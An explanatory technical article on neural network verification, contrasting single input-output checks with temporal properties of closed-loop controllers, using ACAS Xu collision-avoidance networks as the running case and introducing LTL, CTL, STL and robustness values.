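# Temporal properties in neural network verification: specifying behaviour over time

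## What is checked when a neural network is verified?

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that proves statements about trained neural networks. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs tried, a proof covers every input in a given set, even an infinite one. Most work in the field concerns a single evaluation, in which the network maps one input to one output and that output must meet some condition.

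Many networks are evaluated repeatedly. A network that controls a car's speed, for example, runs several times a second, and each output affects the next input. Such a car must meet requirements on its behaviour over time, which are called temporal properties. It must never come too close to the car ahead, for instance, or it must restore a safe gap within a few seconds after another driver cuts in. Computer scientists have studied temporal properties of ordinary programs for more than forty years. Their use on neural networks is more recent and builds on the single-evaluation check.

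### The input-output property

Training adjusts a network's weights. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. A feedforward network computes f in layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants and applies an activation function to the result. Verification research deals mostly with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

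The function f can be hard to understand even when its arithmetic is simple. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) give a network with two inputs, three hidden ReLUs and one output that computes exactly the larger of its inputs. With the same structure but different weights, it is no longer clear what the network computes. Inputs 3 and 2 produce 3.049, 4 and 9 produce 9.026, and 4 and 93 produce 92.79. The network seems to approximate the maximum, but three samples cannot show how large the error gets on other inputs.

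The standard verification problem is to check whether a network f maps every input in a set X into a set Y of acceptable outputs (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). The statement that f does this is an input-output property.

The most common example is local robustness, which means that a small change to a picture does not change its label. This property can be defined mathematically, although nobody can define which pictures show a dog. Bollig remarks that if someone could, a network would probably be unnecessary. For a picture x₀ that the classifier labels correctly, let X contain every picture in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than some small ε, and let Y contain every list of scores in which the correct label scores higher than all the others.

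X is then a box, with a separate range for each input, and Y is a polytope, a region defined by a finite number of linear inequalities. Both are convex, which means they contain the whole straight segment between any two of their points. Such sets are practical because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. If one knows for each ReLU whether its input is positive or negative, f reduces to a linear formula, and the search for an x in X whose output satisfies some further linear inequalities becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. With a curved X, the search would no longer be a linear program. In principle, the restriction loses little generality, since a finite collection of polytopes can approximate any bounded closed region as closely as one likes, though each extra polytope adds work.

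A verifier searches for outputs outside Y, so the complement of Y should be convex. Liu and colleagues therefore also allow Y to be the complement of a polytope. In the robustness example, the complement of Y is not convex, because the network might output any of the other labels, so the verifier treats each of those labels as a separate case.

### Counterexamples, proofs and the three verdicts

A counterexample is an x in X for which f(x) falls outside Y. Verifiers try to find one or to show that there is none, and many do so in that order. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain baseline in the field's annual competition, follows this usual sequence. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool first searches for a counterexample with an attack, which starts from a point in X and moves step by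 step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, returning to X whenever a step leaves it. If the attack fails, the tool computes bounds on the outputs that X can produce. If everything within those bounds lies in Y, no counterexample exists.

Bollig's maximum network is small enough to do this by hand. Its hidden neurons compute a = max(0, x₁ − x₂), b = max(0, x₂) and c = max(0, −x₂), and its output is a + b − c. When both inputs range from 0 to 1, the network meets the requirement that its output be at most 1, since the larger of two such numbers is never above 1. Bounding each neuron separately over this input set X puts a and b between 0 and 1 and c at 0, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This range is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every output that can occur and some that cannot. It is too wide because the calculation lets a and b reach 1 together,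 although a reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and then b is 0 too.

The bound of 2 is too loose to prove the requirement, but it does not refute it, because no input produces an output of 2. A verifier can then split on the one ReLU whose state is undecided. Where x₁ is at least x₂, the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is x₁. Elsewhere, a is 0 and the output is x₂. Neither exceeds 1, so the requirement is proved. If the limit were 0.9, the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would be a counterexample.

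A verifier can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "verified". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "falsified" is correct. Over-approximation loses completeness but preserves soundness, because if the larger set fits inside Y, the true set it contains must fit too.

Splitting restores completeness but can take a very long time, because n undecided ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even with purely linear conditions on inputs and outputs, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Their algorithm extends the simplex method for linear programs and postpones splitting. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatch, and splits on a ReLU only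 after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

The competition penalises wrong verdicts heavily because they are much worse than no verdict. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses 150. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. Tools provide no such evidence for a "verified" verdict, and Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. In the 2026 edition's main track, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN.

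Even a bug-free verifier proves properties of an idealised f. Its proof usually assumes exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds after every operation, and the order of operations can depend on the hardware. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision and order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. This shows that a sound method does not automatically give a guarantee for the deployed system. Because the networks were designed to be malicious, the result does not estimate how often rounding matters in ordinary ones.

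### Property 3 of ACAS Xu

The field's oldest benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tells its own aircraft, the ownship, how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is near. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It has 300 ReLUs, takes five measurements and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

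Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues define the property's set X as follows:

| Measurement | Range in Property 3 |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees to either side |
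| Intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's | at least 3.10 radians (π is exactly opposite) |
| Speed of the ownship | at least 980 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | at least 960 feet per second |

Y contains every list of scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. Y is not convex, since any of the four turns can have a lower score. Its complement is convex, because it is defined by four linear inequalities that must all hold, each requiring "clear of conflict" to score no higher than one of the turns.

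Reluplex verified Property 3 on all 42 networks it applies to, in just under eight hours of computing. Property 8, from the same set of ten, states that after a "weak left" advisory, and with large vertical separation, the network either repeats "weak left" or gives the all-clear. Reluplex falsified it by finding an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. The tool timed out on Property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. The same experiments also tested local robustness on one of the networks. Around one input point, Reluplex found a counterexample at a radius of 0.05 and proved that none exists at 0.025, so the largest safe radius lies between these two values. For another point, the proof at radius 0.1 alone took about four hours.

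These queries are now routine. The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu instances, each with a time limit of about two minutes. Three tools solved all of them, verifying 139 and falsifying 47, while SuperSimple, which never splits, solved 92.

Verifying Property 3 still gives only a narrow guarantee. The two speeds add up to at least 1,940 feet per second and the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart, so if both hold their course they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn at three degrees per second moves the ownship roughly twenty feet sideways. Whether the encounter ends safely depends mostly on altitude and on earlier advisories, and Property 3 puts no condition on either. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

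### From a single output to a run

Answering that question requires a description of how the aircraft move as well as f. The same is true of any network that acts as a controller. For a simpler example, suppose a network keeps a car at a distance from the car ahead. Once a second, it receives the gap between the cars and both their speeds, and outputs an acceleration. The system the network controls is called the plant, and equations describe how its state changes. In this example, a simplified version of those equations is that the new gap equals the old gap plus the lead car's speed minus the following car's speed, and the following car's new speed equals its old speed plus the acceleration.

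The network and the plant form a closed loop, in which each output of the network affects its next input. Suppose the gap is 30 metres, the controlled car's speed is 25 metres per second and the lead car drives at a steady 20. If the network outputs −2, −2 and then −1, the state, written as (gap, speed), goes from (30, 25) to (25, 23), (22, 21) and (21, 20). This sequence of states is a trace, and the three steps it covers are its horizon. One starting state and one steady lead car give only one trace, but a requirement on the closed loop normally has to hold for every trace that begins in some set of starting states, and often for many ways the lead car might drive.

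Researchers largely treat the two tasks as separate fields. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude closed-loop safety from their survey. VNN-COMP's thousands of queries about networks are written in VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries. Networks that act as controllers have their own competition category, in which four tools competed on 12 benchmarks (Sasaki et al., 2026). Some tools, such as CORA from the Technical University of Munich, compete in both VNN-COMP and the controller category.

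### Safety and liveness

Requirements on traces come in two basic kinds, which differ in how they can be refuted. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that the gap never falls below 5 metres. A finite piece of the trace is enough to prove a violation, because once the gap has been 4.8 metres, nothing later can undo it. An input-output property that must hold at every step is a simple safety property, since one bad step refutes it.

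A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, with no deadline, such as "The car eventually reaches its destination." No finite piece of a trace can refute this property, because however long the car has been driving, it might still arrive. Liveness properties are needed because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the programming newsletter Computer Things points out. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the requirement not to hit the car ahead.

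A requirement that something good eventually happens is a safety property if it has a stated deadline, according to an encyclopedia article on WordDisk. For example, if the gap must be back above 20 metres within ten seconds, then ten seconds of trace are enough to show a failure. Bollig gives the typical controller requirement that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, it falls below it again in the near future. This is a safety property if "near" means a fixed number of steps, and a liveness property if no number is given.

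Many requirements combine safety and liveness, for example that the car arrives and never comes within 5 metres of another on the way. Alpern and Schneider (1985) showed in *Defining liveness* that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property, which a finite trace can refute, and a liveness property, which it cannot. A check up to a fixed horizon can therefore find violations of the safety part but not of the liveness part, however long the horizon.

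## Why can a network pass its input-output checks and still fail in use?

A network can satisfy an input-output property on every input in X and still drive the plant it controls out of bounds. This can happen even when the plant's state is a single number.

### Two controllers with the same verdict

Suppose the state x should stay between −1 and 1. At each step the plant turns x into 1.2x + 0.4u, where u is the controller's output. Without control, x grows by a fifth per step, so the controller must push it back towards zero.

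A network with two ReLUs can exactly compute either of the controllers f(x) = −x and f(x) = x. If X and Y are both the interval from −1 to 1, each controller maps X into Y, so a verifier returns "verified" for both.

In the closed loop they behave very differently. The first gives 1.2x − 0.4x = 0.8x, which shrinks towards zero from any starting point. The second gives 1.2x + 0.4x = 1.6x. From a start of 0.5, it leaves the permitted range at the second step:

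| Step | State with f(x) = −x | State with f(x) = x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.256 | 2.048 |

Now suppose an engineer knows the plant, but knows only that the controller has the verified property that u lies between −1 and 1 whenever x does. The next state could then be anything from −1.6 to 1.6. This range exceeds the limits, so the property isn't enough to prove that even the good controller keeps the state within them, although the next state under that controller always lies between −0.8 and 0.8.

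A different Y would not help. To keep the next state within the limits, the output must be at most −0.5 when x is 1 and at least 0.5 when x is −1. No output meets both conditions, so no single set of outputs is acceptable for all of X.

### The plant and the link between input and output

One reason is that the property leaves out the plant. If the actuator were connected backwards, the plant would be 1.2x − 0.4u. The controller f(x) = x would then settle and f(x) = −x would run away, the reverse of what happened before, but the networks and their verdicts would be unchanged. Verification researchers call a check that leaves out the plant "open-loop". In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer argue that such checks alone cannot justify the safety of a controlled system because they ignore the feedback between controller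 and plant.

Adding the plant to the calculation is not enough. The calculation gives a range from −1.6 to 1.6 because it allows x = 1 and u = 1 together, although the good controller outputs −1 at x = 1. The property records which outputs occur somewhere in X, but not which input produces each one. In a closed loop the next input depends on that pairing, so the error grows. If the good controller's output stayed between −1 and 1 for every x, even outside X, the same calculation would bound the state by 1.6 after one step, 2.32 after two and 3.184 after three, while the true state kept shrinking.

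The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes this compounding as a fundamental challenge of closed loops and notes that some closed-loop methods assume the controller could output its extreme values at every state. One way to restore the link is to divide X into small pieces and verify a separate Y for each. This works for the good controller with a few pieces, but the number needed rises steeply as state variables are added, and choosing each Y still requires the plant's equations.

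### Why "eventually" does not fit into a convex set

A check that covers several steps and includes the plant could still run into difficulty if the acceptable traces have to form a convex set. For example, a requirement might be that x is at least 1 at step 1 or at step 2. The traces (x₁, x₂) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy this requirement, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), does not. The set of acceptable traces is therefore not convex, so no box or polytope can match it exactly.

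*Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (2024) extends convexity from sets to temporal formulas. A formula is convex if, whenever two traces satisfy it, every weighted average of the two, taken step by step, also satisfies it. Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani prove that three operators preserve convexity: "and", "next" (the condition holds one step later) and "always". "Always" preserves it because, if two traces stay in a convex set, their average at each step is also in that set.

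Their list leaves out "or", "eventually", "until" and "not". Over a fixed number of steps, "eventually" is an "or" over those steps, which can be non-convex, as the example above shows. "Until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another becomes true, so it reduces to "eventually" when the first condition is always true. "Not" can turn a box into everything outside the box, which is not convex. Particular formulas with these operators may still be convex, but the operators do not guarantee it. For example, "x is at least 1 or at least 2" is convex because it just means that x is at least 1.

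Convexity is useful in practice because checking a finite number of starting states can cover infinitely many. Saoud and colleagues measure the largest disturbance per step that a system can withstand while satisfying a formula. If the plant is linear and the formula is convex, the value for a whole polytope of starting states equals the smallest value among its corners. In one two-dimensional example, the corners of a square had values of 0.417, 0.138, 0.120 and 0.117, and the value for the whole square was 0.117. Checking only the corners would be unsound for "eventually within N steps", since two corners can pass while a point between them fails. In that case, Saoud and colleagues offer a lower bound and a sampling method that gives an approximate answer with a stated level of confidence.

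This obstacle is milder than the other two. A verifier searches for violations, and a trace violates the example requirement if x is below 1 at both steps, which is a convex condition. Combined requirements are harder. Suppose the gap to the car ahead must be back above 20 metres within ten steps whenever it falls below 20. A violation can begin at any step, so the verifier has to treat each possible starting step as a separate case. With a deadline and a fixed horizon, the number of cases is finite, and checking them takes more computing time. If the gap only has to recover eventually, no finite list of cases is enough.

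### The ACAS Xu networks in a closed loop

Katz and colleagues left open whether following the ACAS Xu networks' advice avoids collisions. Five years later, Bak and Tran (2022) showed in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that it does not always avoid them.

The assumptions favour the system. Sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Every run begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range. A run ends in a near mid-air collision if the horizontal distance is below 500 feet while the aircraft have no vertical separation.

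The method rests on a change to the system. Before each evaluation, a modified version rounds the state (relative position, heading and the two speeds) to a grid. The network then receives only a finite number of different inputs, and the researchers can run it on each of them instead of reasoning about its layers. They search backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all collision states into small cells. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 cells once combined with the possible previous advisories and with two kinds of vertical motion.
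2. For each cell, compute exactly which states one second earlier lead into it under a given advisory. This is possible because the equations of motion are linear while the turn rate is fixed.
3. Run the networks on the grid points among those earlier states, and keep only the points at which a network really gives that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none are left, the rounded system cannot reach the cell. If the search arrives at a state more than 60,760 feet out, it has found a complete path to a collision.
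5. Replay that path's starting state with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft now miss each other, use a finer grid and search again.

Bak and Tran prove that continued refinement must either show that the rounded system is safe or find a collision in the original one. In practice, the coarsest grid was enough to find a collision, usually in less than a minute, and the replay confirmed it on the original networks.

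In one of these cases, the network orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear. In another, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the advisories turn it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π, which both represent the same direction. The researchers consider this jump a likely cause.

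Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, while Property 3 applies only to ownships flying at 980 feet per second or more. The networks could therefore satisfy the property and still allow collisions in states it doesn't cover. More properties of the same kind would cover more states, but someone would first have to know which advisory is right in each state, which depends on what the networks advise afterwards.

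Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the ownship's speed was restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they tested speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second. The safety proof is weaker evidence than the collisions because it holds only for the rounded system, which Teuber and colleagues describe as a surrogate. The collisions occur with the original networks, and relaxing the favourable assumptions would not remove them, since a real intruder may also fly straight.

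Random simulation found few of these failures. In batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, an average of 17.07 encounters per batch ended in a collision, or about one in 88,000. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch. Across 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, the fastest ownship to collide flew at 452.3 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 881.6 feet per second.

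These results are now dated because they concern an early prototype. The aviation standards body RTCA issued its performance standard for ACAS Xu in December 2020, according to the references of *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). Researchers still use the prototype. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023) proposes it as a benchmark for controllers, with specific properties and several sets of assumptions about the aircraft. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* also derives closed-loop benchmarks from the familiar open-loop benchmark.

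Teuber and colleagues studied a related family of eight networks, which advise pilots to climb or descend rather than turn. Each network has 270 ReLUs and handles one previous advisory. For intruders in level flight, they proved that the two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" advisories are safe, with no time limit and no rounding. The proof applies to starting states from which a known safe strategy exists, and it excludes the "clear of conflict" advisory.

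The other six networks were unsafe. In one example, the previous advisory told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advised a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. A less exhaustive search with climbing or descending intruders also found failures in the two "safe" networks.

### Who has asked for temporal specifications?

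The case for specifying behaviour over time is older than these findings. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) sorted the properties that researchers had proposed for neural networks into ten categories, including robustness and fairness, and two of the ten involve time.

One category covers requirements on the whole system that contains the network. Correct recognition of objects in camera images is very hard, perhaps impossible, to define formally, but engineers can define what a car that uses the network must do. In the paper's example of an emergency brake, the car's distance to any obstacle must exceed some minimum whenever the car is moving. Seshia and colleagues write this in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on measured quantities over time. The other category covers networks that keep an internal memory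 and networks that learn by acting and receiving rewards. The paper also notes that a requirement on the car does not readily translate into one on the network, a difficulty that later work also faced. In earlier work, the researchers had derived constraints on a network's inputs from a system requirement, but these showed only where to look for counterexamples.

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted one high-level language for specifying the properties of neural networks, because each property had its own format and analysis techniques. The temporal logics LTL and CTL had served this purpose for concurrent programs, but whether a language for neural networks should describe time is a separate question. They came closer to that question when discussing reinforcement learning, where the objective may depend on rewards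 over many or even infinitely many steps, so the analysis has to cover a sequence of observations.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) address the limits of simple input-output constraints without using temporal logic. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, they say that the overwhelming majority of relevant properties cannot be written as such constraints. Their example is that a car must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears. They see the difficulty as defining a stop sign in terms of pixels, which nobody can do, so they use a second network trained to detect it. The requirement then becomes a condition on one evaluation of the two networks together: if the second network detects a sign, the controller must brake. The specification does not cover whether the car stops in time.

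More recent work uses temporal logic directly, though to varying degrees. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents a verification method for systems of several networks with memory. The method accepts any LTL formula, including those with no time limit, but the paper also shows that no algorithm can decide all formulas of that kind. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes "always" and "eventually" in its specification language, but its worked example checks the steering output for a single set of inputs, not behaviour over time.

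### Why the simple format has lasted

Most verifiers still accept only input-output properties. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defends this choice as "sufficiently expressive for commonly-used properties", with local robustness as its example. This defence is fair for image classifiers, which often don't control another system. It is somewhat circular for controllers, because researchers commonly use the properties that their tools accept.

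A better argument for a small common format is that it lets every research group run the same queries and compare results. The ten ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days to check, and some runs never finished. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) gave tools 116 seconds per query, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used the same set. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved the whole set in the 2026 edition. Faster hardware surely contributed, but nobody could have measured the improvement without a fixed set of queries.

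The shared benchmark has also kept researchers focused on single evaluations. Four years after Bak and Tran found collisions, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still tests ACAS Xu's Property 2 one evaluation at a time. The query language also made some closed-loop questions awkward to express. The ACAS Xu loop switches among 45 networks, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the language could not express properties of several networks at once.

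Fast open-loop tools can still help answer closed-loop questions. Teuber and colleagues reduced the requirement in their collision-avoidance proofs to a check on a single step, which let them use an existing input-output verifier. They started from a control strategy that other researchers had already proved safe and derived from it which outputs are acceptable for each input. The resulting conditions were nonlinear and combined up to 112 distinct comparisons, far more than a box and a polytope can express, so they built a layer that breaks the conditions into queries the verifier accepts. Only the proof about the strategy uses the aircraft's equations of motion, so the verifier does not have to handle them.

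## How does temporal logic describe behaviour over time?

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so that a formula can be true or false of a whole trace. Computer scientists adopted it because their notion of correctness, much like input-output properties, did not cover ongoing behaviour. As Pnueli noted in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), the classical approach treated a program as a function that reads its input, computes a result and stops. This left out operating systems, which are not supposed to stop and must respond to requests for as long as they run.

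Pnueli argued that the prevalent notions of correctness reduce to two, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a condition holds throughout the run. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows, as a grant follows a request. Formulas with explicit variables for time could express far more, but Pnueli chose a weaker language. It could not distinguish a response that takes ten milliseconds from one that takes ten seconds, and later logics added such deadlines.

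### Linear temporal logic

The language that grew out of this work is linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its smallest formulas are statements that are true or false at each step of a trace, such as "the gap is at least 5 metres". "Not", "and", "or" and "if … then" combine them in the usual way, and four operators refer to other steps:

- **X φ** ("next"): φ holds at the following step.
- **G φ** ("always", from "globally"): φ holds now and at every later step.
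- **F φ** ("eventually", from "finally"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- **φ U ψ** ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

Some papers write □ for G and ◇ for F. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step, and a system satisfies it if all its traces do.

The order of nested operators matters. "G F (speed is 25)" means that at every step, the speed is 25 or will be later, so the car returns to that speed again and again. "F G (speed is 25)" means that from some step on, the speed is always 25. A car whose speed keeps swinging between 24 and 26, passing through 25 each time, satisfies only the first formula.

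### Traces that end

LTL formulas originally described infinite traces, but simulations and training episodes end. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) therefore uses LTLf, a finite-trace variant, to study controllers trained by trial and error. The operators are the same, except that "always" and "eventually" cover only the remaining steps, and "next" is false at the last step because no step follows.

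Some formulas change meaning on a finite trace. "G F p" and "F G p" are then both true exactly when p holds at the last step. If it does, every step has a step at or after it where p holds, and p also holds "from some step on", because the last step counts. A car whose speed keeps swinging around its target therefore counts as settled if the recording stops while the car is at that speed. An engineer who wants to rule this out has to state how long the speed must stay at the target.

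A finite trace also gives a liveness property such as "F (arrived)", meaning "eventually arrived", an implicit deadline at the end of the trace. If the car has not arrived by then, the property is false on that trace, although a longer run might have satisfied it.

### Requirements on possible futures

An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace, but some requirements concern what a system could still do. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that it must always be possible for a robot to reach a location D. No LTL formula expresses this. Suppose a robot can either wait or drive to D at each step, so that D is always within reach. Removing the option of driving makes D unreachable, but any LTL formula that was true of all the robot's traces is still true of those that remain, because they were all among the original traces.

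Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, can state the requirement. It describes the tree of possible futures that branches from a state. CTL puts a path quantifier in front of every temporal operator, either A for "along every path" or E for "along at least one path". *The Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, by Ben-Ari, Manna and Pnueli, likewise uses separate operators for properties that hold along one path and those that hold along all paths. In CTL, the robot's requirement is AG EF (robot at D), which means that at every step of every path, at least one continuation leads to D.

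CTL cannot express some LTL formulas, such as "F G p". Suppose the robot starts at D and may leave once, at any time, for a single step before returning for good. Every path satisfies "F G (robot at D)", since the robot either never leaves or comes back and stays. The obvious translation into CTL, AF AG (robot at D), is false because on the path where the robot never leaves, it always could, so there is no moment from which every possible future stays at D. A larger logic, CTL*, can express everything that LTL and CTL can.

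If a closed loop involves no chance and no outside influence, each starting state has only one future, so "every path" and "at least one path" mean the same thing. The choice between LTL and CTL matters when other drivers, disturbances or randomness in the network can lead to different futures.

### Measured quantities and deadlines

Requirements on a vehicle usually involve metres and seconds. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for such requirements in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. A signal is a trace in continuous time, with a value at every moment instead of at numbered steps. STL differs from LTL mainly in that its smallest formulas are inequalities of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where f is a function of the state, and that its temporal operators have time intervals attached.

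*An Operator-based approach to STL* (Rousseas and Dimarogonas, 2026) gives a typical definition of the temporal operators. At time t, F[a,b] φ is true if φ holds at some time between t + a and t + b, and G[a,b] φ is true if φ holds throughout that interval. The interval is relative to the time of evaluation, so F[2,5] φ evaluated at time 10 refers to times 12 to 15. The formula φ U[a,b] ψ is true if ψ holds at some moment in the interval and φ holds from time t up to that moment. STL has no "next" operator because continuous time has no next instant.

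Definitions of "φ until ψ" differ on whether φ must still hold at the moment ψ becomes true, which can change whether a behaviour satisfies the property. Rousseas and Dimarogonas require this, while Bacchiani's finite-trace version requires φ only before that moment. Under the stricter rule, "the robot is outside D until it is inside D" can never be true, since the robot would have to be outside and inside D at once.

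Intervals add up when operators are nested. In a later paper, Maler and Ničković describe a requirement that a signal must drop below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300. The inner part of the formula is F[0,600] G[0,300], so a monitor may need 900 time units of signal after the trigger. Nesting also makes it harder to design controllers. Rousseas and Dimarogonas report that most methods based on reachable states handle at most one level of nesting. They propose rules for deeper formulas that give necessary and sufficient conditions for satisfaction.

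### Five ordinary requirements as formulas

The following table translates five common kinds of requirement, with times in seconds. An operator without an interval covers the whole trace.

| Requirement | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stay safe | The gap is never below 5 metres. | G (gap ≥ 5) |
| Arrive by a deadline | The car arrives within ten minutes. | F[0,600] (at destination) |
| Respond whenever triggered | Whenever the gap is below 20 metres, it is back to at least 20 within ten seconds. | G (gap < 20 → F[0,10] gap ≥ 20) |
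| Settle and stay settled | Within 30 seconds, the speed comes within 1 of 25 and stays there for a minute. | F[0,30] G[0,60] (24 ≤ speed ≤ 26) |
| Avoid one place until another is reached | The car keeps off the motorway until it is at the charging station. | (not on motorway) U (at charging station) |

The last formula is false if the car never reaches the charging station, even if it always stays off the motorway. If only the motorway ban matters, the formula needs the alternative "or G (not on motorway)".

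The "settle" formula needs a tolerance. The good controller from the previous section turns x into 0.8x at each step. From 0.5, the state approaches zero but never equals it, so "F (x = 0)" is false. "F G (x is within 0.01 of zero)" is true, because the state stays within that range from step 18 on. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) likewise use an exponentially decaying signal to illustrate that their logic cannot express convergence in the limit.

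The formula must also include the level at which the speed settles. A requirement that the speed settle at some unspecified level needs a language that can refer to unknown values. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) covers this kind of requirement.

### The robustness value

A yes-or-no verdict does not show how close a trace came to the opposite verdict. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of two signals that both satisfy "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One satisfies it so narrowly that a little noise makes it fail.

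The robustness value measures this margin. The version in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* by Donzé and Maler (2010) follows the structure of the formula. At time t, the value of each kind of formula is as follows:

- f(x) ≥ 0 has the value of f at time t. For "gap ≥ 10", this is the gap minus 10.
- "Not φ" has minus the value of φ.
- "φ and ψ" has the smaller of the two values, and "φ or ψ" has the larger.
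- G[a,b] φ has the smallest value that φ takes between t + a and t + b.
- F[a,b] φ has the largest value that φ takes in that interval.
- For φ U[a,b] ψ, consider each time t′ in the interval. Take the smaller of ψ's value at t′ and the lowest value of φ from t up to t′. The result for the formula is the largest of these numbers.

For example, the requirement "whenever the gap is below 10, it is back to at least 10 within two steps", checked from steps 0 to 3, is written G[0,3] (gap < 10 → F[0,2] gap ≥ 10), where the intervals count steps. The check at step 3 extends two steps ahead, so the trace must run to step 5.

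"If the gap is below 10, then it recovers" means "the gap is at least 10, or it recovers". At each step, the value is therefore the larger of two numbers: the current gap minus 10, and the highest gap from now to two steps ahead, minus 10. The second number already covers the current step, so it is never the smaller one. For the gaps 14, 11, 9, 8, 12, 13, and for the same trace with 9 in place of 12, the calculation gives:

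| Step | Gaps in the window | Value | Gaps after the change | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14, 11, 9 | +4 | 14, 11, 9 | +4 |
| 1 | 11, 9, 8 | +1 | 11, 9, 8 | +1 |
| 2 | 9, 8, 12 | +2 | 9, 8, 9 | −1 |
| 3 | 8, 12, 13 | +3 | 8, 9, 13 | +3 |

"Always" takes the smallest value, so the original trace gets +1 and the changed one gets −1. A trace satisfies the formula if its value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. Fainekos and Pappas treat zero as inconclusive, since "gap ≥ 10" and "gap > 10" both have the value 0 when the gap is exactly 10. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) follows them, but some other papers count zero as satisfaction.

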